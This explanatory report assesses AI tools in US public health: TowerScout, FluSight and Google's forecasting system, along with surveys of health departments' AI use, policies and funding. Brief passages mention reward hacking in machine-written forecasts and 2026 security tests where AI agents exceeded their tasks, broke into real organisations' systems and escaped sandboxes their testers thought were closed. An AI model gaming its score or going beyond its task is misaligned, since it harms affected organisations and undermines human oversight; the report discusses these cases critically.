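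From their published descriptions, TowerScout, the news sorter and the emergency department software do not appear to be agentic, because each does one fixed task without planning its own steps. FluSight accepts forecasts made by any method. Its 2025–26 entries included forecasts from an AI system that writes its own forecasting programs, and these are the nearest thing to field evidence on agents.

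### TowerScout

Legionnaires' disease is a severe pneumonia that kills about one in ten patients. The bacteria that cause it can grow in badly maintained cooling towers, whose fans spread contaminated mist across a neighbourhood. Investigators need to find, test and clean every tower near the patients. Most US cities keep no register of towers, so staff search aerial photographs by eye.

Wong, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Automated cooling tower detection through deep learning for Legionnaires' disease outbreak investigations*, trained TowerScout on 2,051 images containing 7,292 cooling towers. TowerScout uses two image models. The first finds possible towers and gives each a probability. TowerScout rejects those below 0.25, accepts those at 0.65 or above, and uses the second model to classify the rest.

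The researchers then tested TowerScout on 548 images that experts had labelled by hand. Sensitivity is the share of visible towers that TowerScout found, and predictive value is the share of its detections that were towers. These measures correspond to recall and citation precision in the tests of deep research tools.

| City | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Philadelphia | 95.1% | 90.1% |
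| Boston | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Athens, Georgia | 86.9% | 85.5% |

TowerScout's training data included other images from New York and Philadelphia but none from Boston or Athens, so the lower figures are a better guide for a health department elsewhere. Athens had only 61 towers, so the true sensitivity there could be as low as 76 or as high as 94 per cent. All the figures exclude towers not visible from above, and TowerScout can't identify towers with fans on the side.

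The model's false detections included water towers and patio umbrellas, which an investigator can quickly dismiss. A missed cooling tower could be the one making people ill, so the researchers designed the model to catch as many cooling towers as possible and relied on human reviewers to rule out false detections.

In a timed test on 45 blocks of Manhattan, TowerScout marked 351 possible towers in 7.6 seconds, while four epidemiologists took 84 minutes on average. The epidemiologists' counts ranged from 269 to 375, so expert searches of the same streets are not very consistent. Having someone check TowerScout's detections, at five seconds each, would add 29 minutes, but the total would still be almost two-thirds less than the epidemiologists' average.

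In *AI's Role in Stopping Legionnaires' Disease*, the CDC reports that TowerScout cuts search time by 98 per cent, from four hours to five minutes, and saves more than 280 hours a year. It does not say whether the five minutes include review. Saving 280 hours would take about 71 searches a year, but Wong and colleagues counted at least 24 outbreak investigations in just under three years, or about eight a year. An investigation may need several searches, and use may have grown since their count ended in February 2024. The CDC also credits TowerScout with reducing infections and saving lives, but gives no figure for either.

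Utah's experience suggests that a wide search needs much more checking than the published predictive values imply. The state's mapping office ran TowerScout for the health department on aerial images of towns and large buildings across the state. *Results Update* (Neemann, 2023) reports that the model made 6,324 detections with a confidence above 0.5, and staff who reviewed them confirmed 1,561 tower locations, about a quarter as many. One location may contain several towers, so fewer than three-quarters of the detections may have been wrong. False detections were still probably more common than in the published test. The New York and Philadelphia test images came from addresses with cooling towers, while a statewide search covers many places that have none, where the model can mistake other objects for towers.

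### News articles and emergency departments

The CDC's news program processes roughly 8,000 articles a day, according to Nextgov/FCW. AI sorts, categorises and summarises them, so staff no longer have to find, read and tag every relevant story themselves. There is no published accuracy figure, and overall accuracy would not help much. If 20 of the 8,000 articles described a new outbreak, a program that rejected everything would be 99.75 per cent accurate. A better test would be to find the earliest article about each confirmed outbreak and check whether the program had passed it on.

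The emergency department software belongs to the National Syndromic Surveillance Program, which collects patient data, without names, from thousands of emergency departments. The software scans the data in near real time for unusual patterns, such as a cluster of similar symptoms in one area. Nextgov/FCW reports that machine learning helps the software find anomalies earlier and more accurately, but again gives no figure for the improvement.

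To judge the software, a health department would need to know how many false alarms it raises, as well as how many outbreaks it catches and how early. Suppose it checked ten symptoms in each of 3,000 counties every day and raised an alert whenever a count was so high that chance would produce it only once in 1,000 checks. Staff would get about 30 false alarms a day. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but delay the detection of real outbreaks.

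### FluSight

FluSight has the most thorough public evaluation of the four. The CDC has run the challenge almost every year since the 2013–14 season. Teams from universities, companies and government submit weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions. The CDC combines many of these forecasts into an ensemble, which it uses in its public forecasts.

A forecast consists of ranges as well as a single number, so the CDC uses the weighted interval score, in which lower is better. For each range, the score is its width plus a penalty if the real number falls outside:

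> interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance outside the range

Here α is the probability the forecast gives to numbers outside the range. Suppose a team gives an 80 per cent chance that a state will have between 100 and 200 admissions, so α is 0.2. If the state has 150, the score is 100, the width of the range. If it has 230, the score is 100 + 10 × 30, or 400. A more cautious team that forecast 80 to 260 with the same probability would score 180 in both cases. The formula therefore penalises both false confidence and ranges too wide to be useful. The full score is a weighted average of the scores for several ranges and the error of the median forecast.

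The CDC compares each flu forecasting model with a baseline that repeats last week's number. In 2021–22, only six of 23 models beat this baseline, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024). In 2025–26, the CDC's ensemble ranked seventh of 39 models and was one of 12 that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, according to the CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026).

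The ensemble performed badly when hospitals most needed a warning. Even its 95 per cent ranges missed the rise in admissions in late December 2025 and the fall in mid-January. The CDC reports this failure, which makes the evaluation much more useful than the 94 per cent success rate for Deep Research.

AI has shown no clear advantage in ten seasons of CDC flu forecasting. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, found that no type of model was consistently the best. In the earlier seasons, statistical models generally did better than machine learning. The CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, and teams tended to improve with experience.

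In October 2026 the CDC opened a forecasting website with more local detail. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), the agency said the site identifies peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches at state level, and up to a week and a half earlier in communities. The new method uses estimates of epidemic trends, and WSB-TV does not mention agents. The site opened before the winter peak, so the figures presumably come from earlier seasons, and this winter will be a better test.

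### An AI system that writes forecasting programs

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) system writes programs that forecast admissions. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers give a language model a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, sometimes with a research idea to try. The model writes a program, and the system runs it in a sandbox, isolated from other systems, and scores the result.

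A search algorithm then chooses which program the model should rewrite next. It favours programs with good scores but adds a bonus for those the model has rarely rewritten, so it can return to an older program when newer versions stop getting better. Scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs. ERA is agentic in the sense that each step depends on the results so far and nobody directs it between steps, but the forecasting program it produces is ordinary software.

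In the main test, the researchers ran ERA retrospectively on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season. For each forecasting period, ERA developed programs and chose one using the previous six weeks of data. The chosen program then forecast hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. ERA's forecasts had an average weighted interval score of 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble.

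In a separate three-week comparison, 14 of ERA's forecasting strategies beat the ensemble. Ten combined the methods of two existing models, and two used ideas from Google's own deep research tool. The tool's suggestions did not have to be right because ERA could test each one and discard the failures, whereas an epidemiologist has no automatic way to test a deep research report on vaccination law.

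The replay had a serious flaw because ERA's program could use end-of-season figures that forecasters did not have at the time. Hospitals often report late or correct their figures. If a state first reported 60 admissions and later corrected the figure to 100, the program could start from 100, while a live forecaster would have had to start from 60.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that this explained virtually all of Google's 11 per cent advantage. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest data point later changed. A relative score below 1 means that Google did better than the CDC ensemble:

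| Later change in the data | Share of forecasts | Google's relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The machine-written programs and the CDC's ensemble performed equally well when the data hardly changed. Forecasts for a single date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28 per cent of the total difference, and holiday reports are especially prone to correction. It was still impressive that the programs matched the ensemble, but the test did not show that they were better.

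### Live results from 2025–26

Google then entered the live competition, where forecasters cannot use later corrections to the data. From November 2025, it submitted weekly forecasts of influenza in every state, up to four weeks ahead, according to Google Research. It also forecast COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in babies and older people. By February 2026, the CDC was including Google's model in its influenza ensemble, according to the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026).

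*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in live forecasting, a combination of machine-written programs consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for the three diseases. Bracher and Funk, who had pointed out the flaw in the earlier test, accept the new result and note that Google's system topped the leader board for all three. When the CDC published its influenza evaluation in September, Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google had come first.

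One season is not much evidence of lasting superiority, because rankings can change quickly. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that another AI model, Influpaint, ranked 24th of 27 in FluSight by average score in 2023–24 and first of 36 a year later. Measured relative to the baseline, it ranked 11th in that second season. Influpaint's developers had improved it between seasons, and Google had also substantially revised its system after the COVID-19 replay. Google's success with three diseases makes luck a less likely explanation, but all three results come from the same winter. Ranking first over the whole season also does not show that Google's forecasts caught the sudden rise in late December.

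The result is good evidence that AI can do a long technical task with little direction if the task has a reliable automatic score. But Martinson and colleagues found that the choice of scoring rule mattered for preventing reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the job properly. They also used an automated judge to check that the programs followed the epidemiological theories they were supposed to use.

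A forecast of hospital admissions can be checked against the actual number within weeks. Most public health work that the CDC might give to an agent can't be scored this way. For example, if an agent dismisses an alert about a small cluster of illness, nobody may ever find out whether it was right.

*EpiGuard* (2026) comes closer to that kind of work. It describes an agentic early-warning platform in which a language model assesses evidence, selects from a pool of forecasting models and writes a report. The platform also saves the steps of successful runs as procedures for reuse. The researchers tested its forecasts on official data from China and the United States. In a case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection often caught from fresh produce, the platform forecast four weeks of case counts from the previous 12 and captured the rise before the official outbreak notice.

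The case study is promising, but it covers a single past outbreak. Cyclosporiasis cases rise in the United States most summers, so a forecast based on the time of year might also have predicted an increase. The case study also cannot show how often the platform would raise false alarms. Measuring that would require running the platform live for at least a season and counting every warning.

### Do these tools get enough vetting?

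In September 2026 the physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argued in the *American Journal of Public Health* that AI was entering public health practice haphazardly and without adequate vetting. They accept that it could detect disease earlier and help limited staff do more. But they write that many tools lack the validation standards and safeguards that apply to other health interventions, and that vendors and the agencies adopting them often play down the risks, according to CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*. Tools built on data from a health system that has served some groups badly can also work badly for those groups.

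TowerScout and FluSight are the best answer to concerns about validation. The TowerScout paper reports the tool's errors city by city, and the CDC scores influenza forecasts against actual hospital admissions every season. Few older public health methods get this much scrutiny. When four epidemiologists searched the same part of Manhattan, their counts differed by more than 100 cooling towers, and probably nobody would have measured that difference without the comparison with AI. Waiting for perfect validation can also cause harm if a contaminated tower keeps running in the meantime.

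TowerScout's results do not extend to agents, or to the news sorter and the emergency department software, for which the CDC has published no comparable results. Adirim and Molten also want developers to validate tools separately for different populations, including rural residents. TowerScout's results support this, since its sensitivity was lowest in Athens, the smallest city in the test. A rural health department could check the model against a few dozen towers it already knows before relying on it in an outbreak.

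### Agents that act on other systems

None of these systems edits a patient's record, orders a test or contacts a family. If TowerScout mistakes a patio umbrella for a cooling tower, an investigator deletes the mark. A wrong forecast may lead a hospital to schedule too few nurses, but it doesn't change the surveillance data. The good results therefore provide hardly any evidence about agents that would act on health department systems, and the CDC does not appear to have published a field test of one.

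Security tests outside public health give some reason for caution about AI agents. In 2026, several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents with internet access had gone beyond their tasks during such tests, in some cases breaking into the systems of real organisations. The tests measured hacking ability, some with the usual safeguards switched off, so they do not show how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary office work.

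An agent under the CDC's strategy would share the main conditions of the 2026 incidents if it had open internet access and could also run code or log in to other systems. That could include an agent that collects and combines surveillance data from state databases, as the agentic objective seems to call for, or one that follows up news reports by querying outside systems. A deep research tool also has internet access but can usually do less damage, because it mostly reads pages. ERA runs its programs in a sandbox, which is much safer as long as the sandbox is closed. In some of the 2026 incidents, the testers mistakenly believed their sandbox was closed.

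The CDC could test an agent that takes actions without exposing real records. For three months, the agent would propose changes to a copy of a surveillance database with no internet connection, while staff handled the same cases as usual. Specialists would then review every case where the agent and staff disagreed, without knowing which decision was the agent's. They would also need to check a sample of the cases where the agent and staff agreed, because both can make the same mistake.

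## What surveys show about state and local health departments

The CDC's guidance works only in a health department that can write an AI policy, approve tools, train its staff and find someone with time to check the output. Surveys suggest that most state agencies can do at least part of this, but many small local departments cannot yet.

### AI use and AI policies

In January and February 2024, the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) surveyed a random sample of 1,200 local health departments, and 43 per cent responded. According to NACCHO's *2024 Public Health Informatics Profile Highlights Need for Increased Investments* (2024), 5 per cent were using AI. Among large departments, 24 per cent were using it or planned to within a year, compared with 7 per cent of medium-sized departments and 5 per cent of small ones.

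The CDC cites that survey in its generative AI guidance as evidence that drafting communications is "already the most common use" of generative AI in local departments that have adopted AI. But 5 per cent of roughly 516 replies is only about 26 departments, and they answered two years before the CDC published the guidance.

Use has grown since then. In February 2026, a taskforce of the Association of Ohio Health Commissioners sent 26 questions to the state's 111 local health districts, and 54 replied. *AI Adoption in Ohio's Local Health Districts* (Schott and Warner, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of respondents knew of AI use in their district.

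The best figures for the states come from *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026), a report by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO). It gives early results from 41 state and territorial health agencies, which is most of them. The results are part of ASTHO's 2025 profile, so the agencies probably answered before the CDC's guidance came out.

Chief information officers have also answered questions about whole state governments, including departments that have nothing to do with health. Their 2025 survey is the basis for NASCIO's *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report from their national association, and for an article in Smart Cities Dive. The table compares the three groups:

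| | State and territorial health agencies | Ohio local health districts | Whole state governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | ASTHO | Schott and Warner | NASCIO, Smart Cities Dive |
| Use AI | About 66% | 83% | 82% (generative AI in daily work) |
| Have an AI policy | 64% | 28% | 88% (including looser guardrails) |
| Train staff | Not reported | At most 35% (formal training) | 71% |
| Have enterprise tools | About a third | Most users have free tools | Not reported |

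The ASTHO figures are approximate. Most of the percentages fit a base of 44 agencies, not 41. The 16 agencies with enterprise tools appear as 32 per cent, but 16 out of 44 is 36 per cent.

The information officers report many more policies than the health officials do. Only 52 per cent of the health agencies said they operate under a statewide AI policy, and another 11 per cent had their own. Part of the gap arises because NASCIO also counts security policies and "flexible guardrails", and ASTHO includes territories. But some health agencies may not know that a statewide policy applies to them, and if so, their staff are unlikely to be following it.

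Agencies' policies also often omit topics that the CDC recommends covering. ASTHO's percentages for policy topics are consistent with a total of 32 agencies, apparently the 28 with a policy and four still writing one. Of these, 81 per cent covered data governance, privacy and security, but only 59 per cent covered evaluation and accountability. Half covered transparency, and about a third covered leadership and workforce readiness.

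In Ohio, 93 per cent of the districts did not let staff use AI tools with sensitive data. Only 28 per cent had a written AI policy, so at least 65 per cent must have relied on a spoken rule or a more general data policy. Nearly half had no formal approval of AI from information technology or legal staff, and a third could not identify who made decisions about AI.

### Hardly any data on agents

None of ASTHO's listed answers mentions agentic AI or deep research. An agency whose epidemiologists used ChatGPT's deep research mode every day would fall into the same category as one that used ChatGPT to reword emails. The category "chatbots and conversational agents", which 20 per cent of agencies chose, does not show agentic AI use either, because a chatbot that answers questions about clinic opening times need not be agentic in GAO's sense.

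The only figures that separate agentic AI from generative AI cover whole state governments. Eight states reported having some agentic tools in production, according to Government Technology, while 82 per cent of the state information officers said that employees used generative AI in their daily work. The agentic tools could be in any department, and nothing shows that a health department runs one. Delaware has been more cautious. In July 2025, its AI commission approved a framework for a "sandbox" in which to test agentic products.

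There is no good estimate of how many health departments have tried the tools in the CDC's agentic guidance. ASTHO could get one by asking in its next profile whether staff use deep research tools and whether any AI system can change a record or send a message without a person approving it.

### What self-reports can establish

A health officer can usually say whether the department has a written AI policy. AI use is harder to report because staff can open a free chatbot without telling anyone, and the Ohio figure covers only known use.

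The wording of a question also makes a large difference to the results. In July and August 2025, the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) emailed a survey to its members and received 393 responses. APHL does not report how many people it invited, so the response rate cannot be calculated. Its *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Public Health Laboratories* (2026) reports that 34 per cent of respondents said they currently used AI at work, but 44 per cent chose "occasionally" or higher when another question offered levels of use. The gap was wider for personal use, at 46 and 76 per cent. Someone who had tried a chatbot twice could reasonably answer no to the first question and "occasionally" to the second.

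People interested in a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it. In Ohio, 45 of the 54 districts that replied (83 per cent) used AI. If none of the 57 districts that did not reply used AI, the true share would be 41 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 92 per cent. On the same assumptions, the share with a written policy could be from 14 to 65 per cent. These assumptions are extreme, but they show how little the survey can establish about the districts that did not reply.

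Self-reports are least reliable on time savings. From December 2025 to January 2026, 299 county employees in New York answered NYSAC's *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey*, which covered 67 departments, not only health. Of the employees, 188 used generative AI, and 77 per cent of those users reported saving time. To answer accurately, they would have had to know how long the work would have taken without AI, and they may have forgotten times when the tool slowed them down. Reported time savings also don't show whether the work was correct.

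The CDC's own survey, the 2025 Epidemiology and Laboratory Capacity Health Information Systems Survey, is the hardest to interpret because the CDC's guidance cites responses without giving the sample size, response rate, question wording or percentages. The CDC states that "many" agencies that have adopted AI use generative AI in their daily work, which is almost true by definition. The reported uses, none of which requires an agent, are drafting documents, summarising meetings, writing code, preparing communications and piloting chatbots.

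The CDC adds that agencies "consistently report" time savings, less administrative work and better documentation, but acknowledges that the agencies' methods for measuring returns are still developing. The survey shares its name with a CDC grant programme. If the respondents were grant recipients, they were describing their work to a funder, which makes it more important to have figures that support these claims.

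### Sixty hours of meetings

The CDC's most specific state or local example is a state health and human services department that used generative AI on transcripts of its planning meetings. The department, which the CDC does not name, had logged more than 60 hours of discussion about modernising its data systems. Staff told the CDC in July 2025 that AI could find the common themes in about 1.5 hours, and estimated that one session would take seven hours by hand.

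Only the 60 hours of meetings sounds like a recorded figure. The 1.5 hours may have been timed, but the CDC presents it as an approximate report from staff. The seven hours is an estimate of how long the work would have taken, and the CDC's account doesn't show that anyone did it.

It is also unclear whether the 1.5 hours covers one session or all of them, and the CDC does not give the number of sessions. If there were ten six-hour sessions, manual review would take 70 hours. AI would save 55 of those hours if it needed 1.5 hours per session, or 68.5 if it needed 1.5 hours in total. If there were 30 two-hour sessions, manual review would take 210 hours, and AI would save 165 or 208.5 hours. The CDC's account is consistent with all four estimates, although the highest is almost four times the lowest, and none of them subtracts time for human review.

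Staff confirmed the themes the AI found, but nobody reported checking whether it had missed any. The department could have asked two employees to read three transcripts and list the themes before seeing the AI's list. At seven hours per transcript, this would have taken 42 hours of staff time, which is a lot for a small project. Having them read only one would have taken 14 hours and still shown whether the AI had missed something important, such as a complaint that only the laboratory staff had raised.

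Even so, this was a sensible use of AI. The department already had the material, so the tool did not have to find it, and the reviewers could include people who had been present. They would be much more likely to notice an invented recommendation than an epidemiologist would be when reading about another state's laws. For the same reasons, the example provides little evidence about deep research.

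The CDC describes all its state and local examples as "practical, low-risk" uses, but that description is doubtful for the several agencies that experimented with AI to redact sensitive information from documents. If the tool misses a patient's name and the agency releases the document, the agency cannot undo the disclosure. The agencies kept people involved in every privacy step, but they also said that AI reduced the time spent on routine review, which should catch missed names.

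The CDC took another example from a December 2024 publication by the National Association of Counties. In it, county human services agencies use AI to draft case summaries and prepare referrals, with staff remaining the "author of record". All the state and local examples are about generative AI, so the CDC has not shown a health department outside the federal government using the tools it recommends in its agentic guidance.

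### Where the money could come from

The costs of AI include training and staff time as well as licences. Only 25 per cent of state information officers said they had dedicated funding for AI, according to Smart Cities Dive. Mead, writing for the Network for Public Health Law, identified two federal programmes that might pay for some health projects involving AI.

The CDC's Implementation Center Program uses money from the Public Health Infrastructure Grant to help health departments and their partners modernise data systems. One of its three priority areas, Frontier Solutions, covers emerging technologies such as AI that improve data exchange and performance. Mead wrote in July 2026 that the programme was ramping back up and that jurisdictions might be able to join its second wave. Their projects would have to fit its priorities of chronic disease, maternal and child health, cancer reporting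 and detecting biological threats.

The Rural Health Transformation Program funds states to improve rural healthcare. Mead described AI projects in two states' proposals:

- **Texas** proposed an initiative called Lone Star Advanced AI and Telehealth, to reduce administrative work, identify the patients at greatest risk and improve services.
- **Alaska** proposed Spark Technology and Innovation, which would train healthcare providers to use AI and increase the number of hospitals and clinics that have it.

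These projects are mainly for people who treat patients. A county epidemiologist who wants a deep research licence and two hours to check each report would get little from either. The Implementation Center Program is closer to public health work, but its AI money is for exchanging data, which is done by software connected to surveillance systems. As Mead describes them, neither programme steadily funds the research and review that the CDC's agentic guidance covers.

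### Who benefits from free guidance

Mead argues that guidance is valuable, but the departments best equipped to use it are probably those that already have the most resources. She doubts that AI will transform health departments in general without sustained funding for tools, training and staff time.

The local surveys support her. In Ohio, smaller districts were less likely to have formal governance, and only 25 per cent of those serving 50,000 people or fewer had formal AI training. In the 2024 national survey, more than 60 per cent of local departments had no staff dedicated to informatics, and 66 per cent called lack of funding for informatics a major challenge. The de Beaumont Foundation's *PH WINS Pulse Check Infographic* lists workforce strain among the main findings of a March 2026 survey of state and local public health workers, which had 4,827 respondents and a response rate of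 36 per cent.

State agencies answered differently when ASTHO asked about obstacles to using AI. Sixty-four per cent chose a lack of established guidance, 55 per cent a lack of skills or knowledge, and only 39 per cent a lack of resources such as money and staff. The CDC's guidance therefore addresses the states' most common complaint, but 27 per cent also wanted evaluation data on uses that others had tested, and the CDC has mostly not provided such data.

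Free guidance is most useful for work that a department does only once. Suppose it takes 40 hours to write an AI policy from scratch. That is 12 minutes per employee in a department of 200, but half a working week per employee in a department of two. A good template could cut the work to a few hours, and the smallest departments would gain the most.

Tatiana Lin and Shelby Rowell of the Kansas Health Institute, whose policy guide the CDC recommends, told ASTHO (2026) that they had helped Guam's health department write a policy, using a survey of the department's staff. They were also preparing a template for Colorado's local health departments, including rural ones with one or two employees. Over three years, the institute and a university partner had held more than 90 training sessions for about 9,000 people. This attendance shows demand for training, though it doesn't measure what people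 learned.

Ohio is sharing costs in a similar way. More than 450 people attended its three online training sessions, and the taskforce is writing a policy template that reflects the state's laws on records and data. It is also developing a method for comparing vendors and a pilot that would give every district access to paid AI tools. One vendor review for 111 districts is much cheaper than 111 separate ones and probably better than most small districts could manage alone.

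For a county, state contracts are probably the simplest of the purchasing routes that the CDC suggests. FedRAMP authorisation is evidence about a product's security, but it does not lower the price. The CDC also lists the federal OneGov agreements, but a county would need to check whether it can buy under them.

None of this eliminates the time needed for review. Checking the 30 cells in the measles table would take about two and a half hours in a department of any size, and the next table would take just as long. A free licence, including any from the CDC's planned partnership with an AI provider, could even increase total review time by encouraging staff to produce more reports. Mead's argument is therefore strongest for review time, which a department has to spend every year, and weaker for policies and training materials.

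The Public Health Infrastructure Grant pays for the Implementation Center Program and also supported the free Kansas template and training. If the grant ended, small departments could keep the template but would lose the people who help them adapt it.

### "How" and "if"

The American Public Health Association's (APHA) *AI use in public health should be a 'how,' not an 'if'* describes professionals as increasingly exploring ways to streamline their work with AI, "albeit with safeguards", which is close to the CDC's position. APHA's governing council approved a policy brief on the equitable use of AI in the workforce in October 2024 (APHA, 2025). At APHA's 2025 annual meeting, Kais Gadhoumi of Duke University said that AI could become an essential tool with the right guardrails and policies (Meador, *Public health leaders explore AI's potential*).

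The association also publishes the *American Journal of Public Health*, where Adirim and Molten warned in September 2026 that AI was entering practice without adequate vetting. The two positions are compatible if "how" includes testing a tool before staff depend on it.

The title is right for many departments. Most of the Ohio districts that replied already had staff using AI, and a ban would probably move some of that use to personal phones. But about a third of state and territorial health agencies reported no AI use, and under the CDC's guidance, an agency without people to review the output should wait. Whether to use AI is still a reasonable question for them, especially deep research, whose reports can take hours to check.

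Rowell told ASTHO that leaders should neither ban AI nor let it run without oversight, and that their job continues after they sign a policy. A third of the Ohio districts had no clear decision-maker. A small department could start, without a grant, by naming the person who decides which uses to allow.
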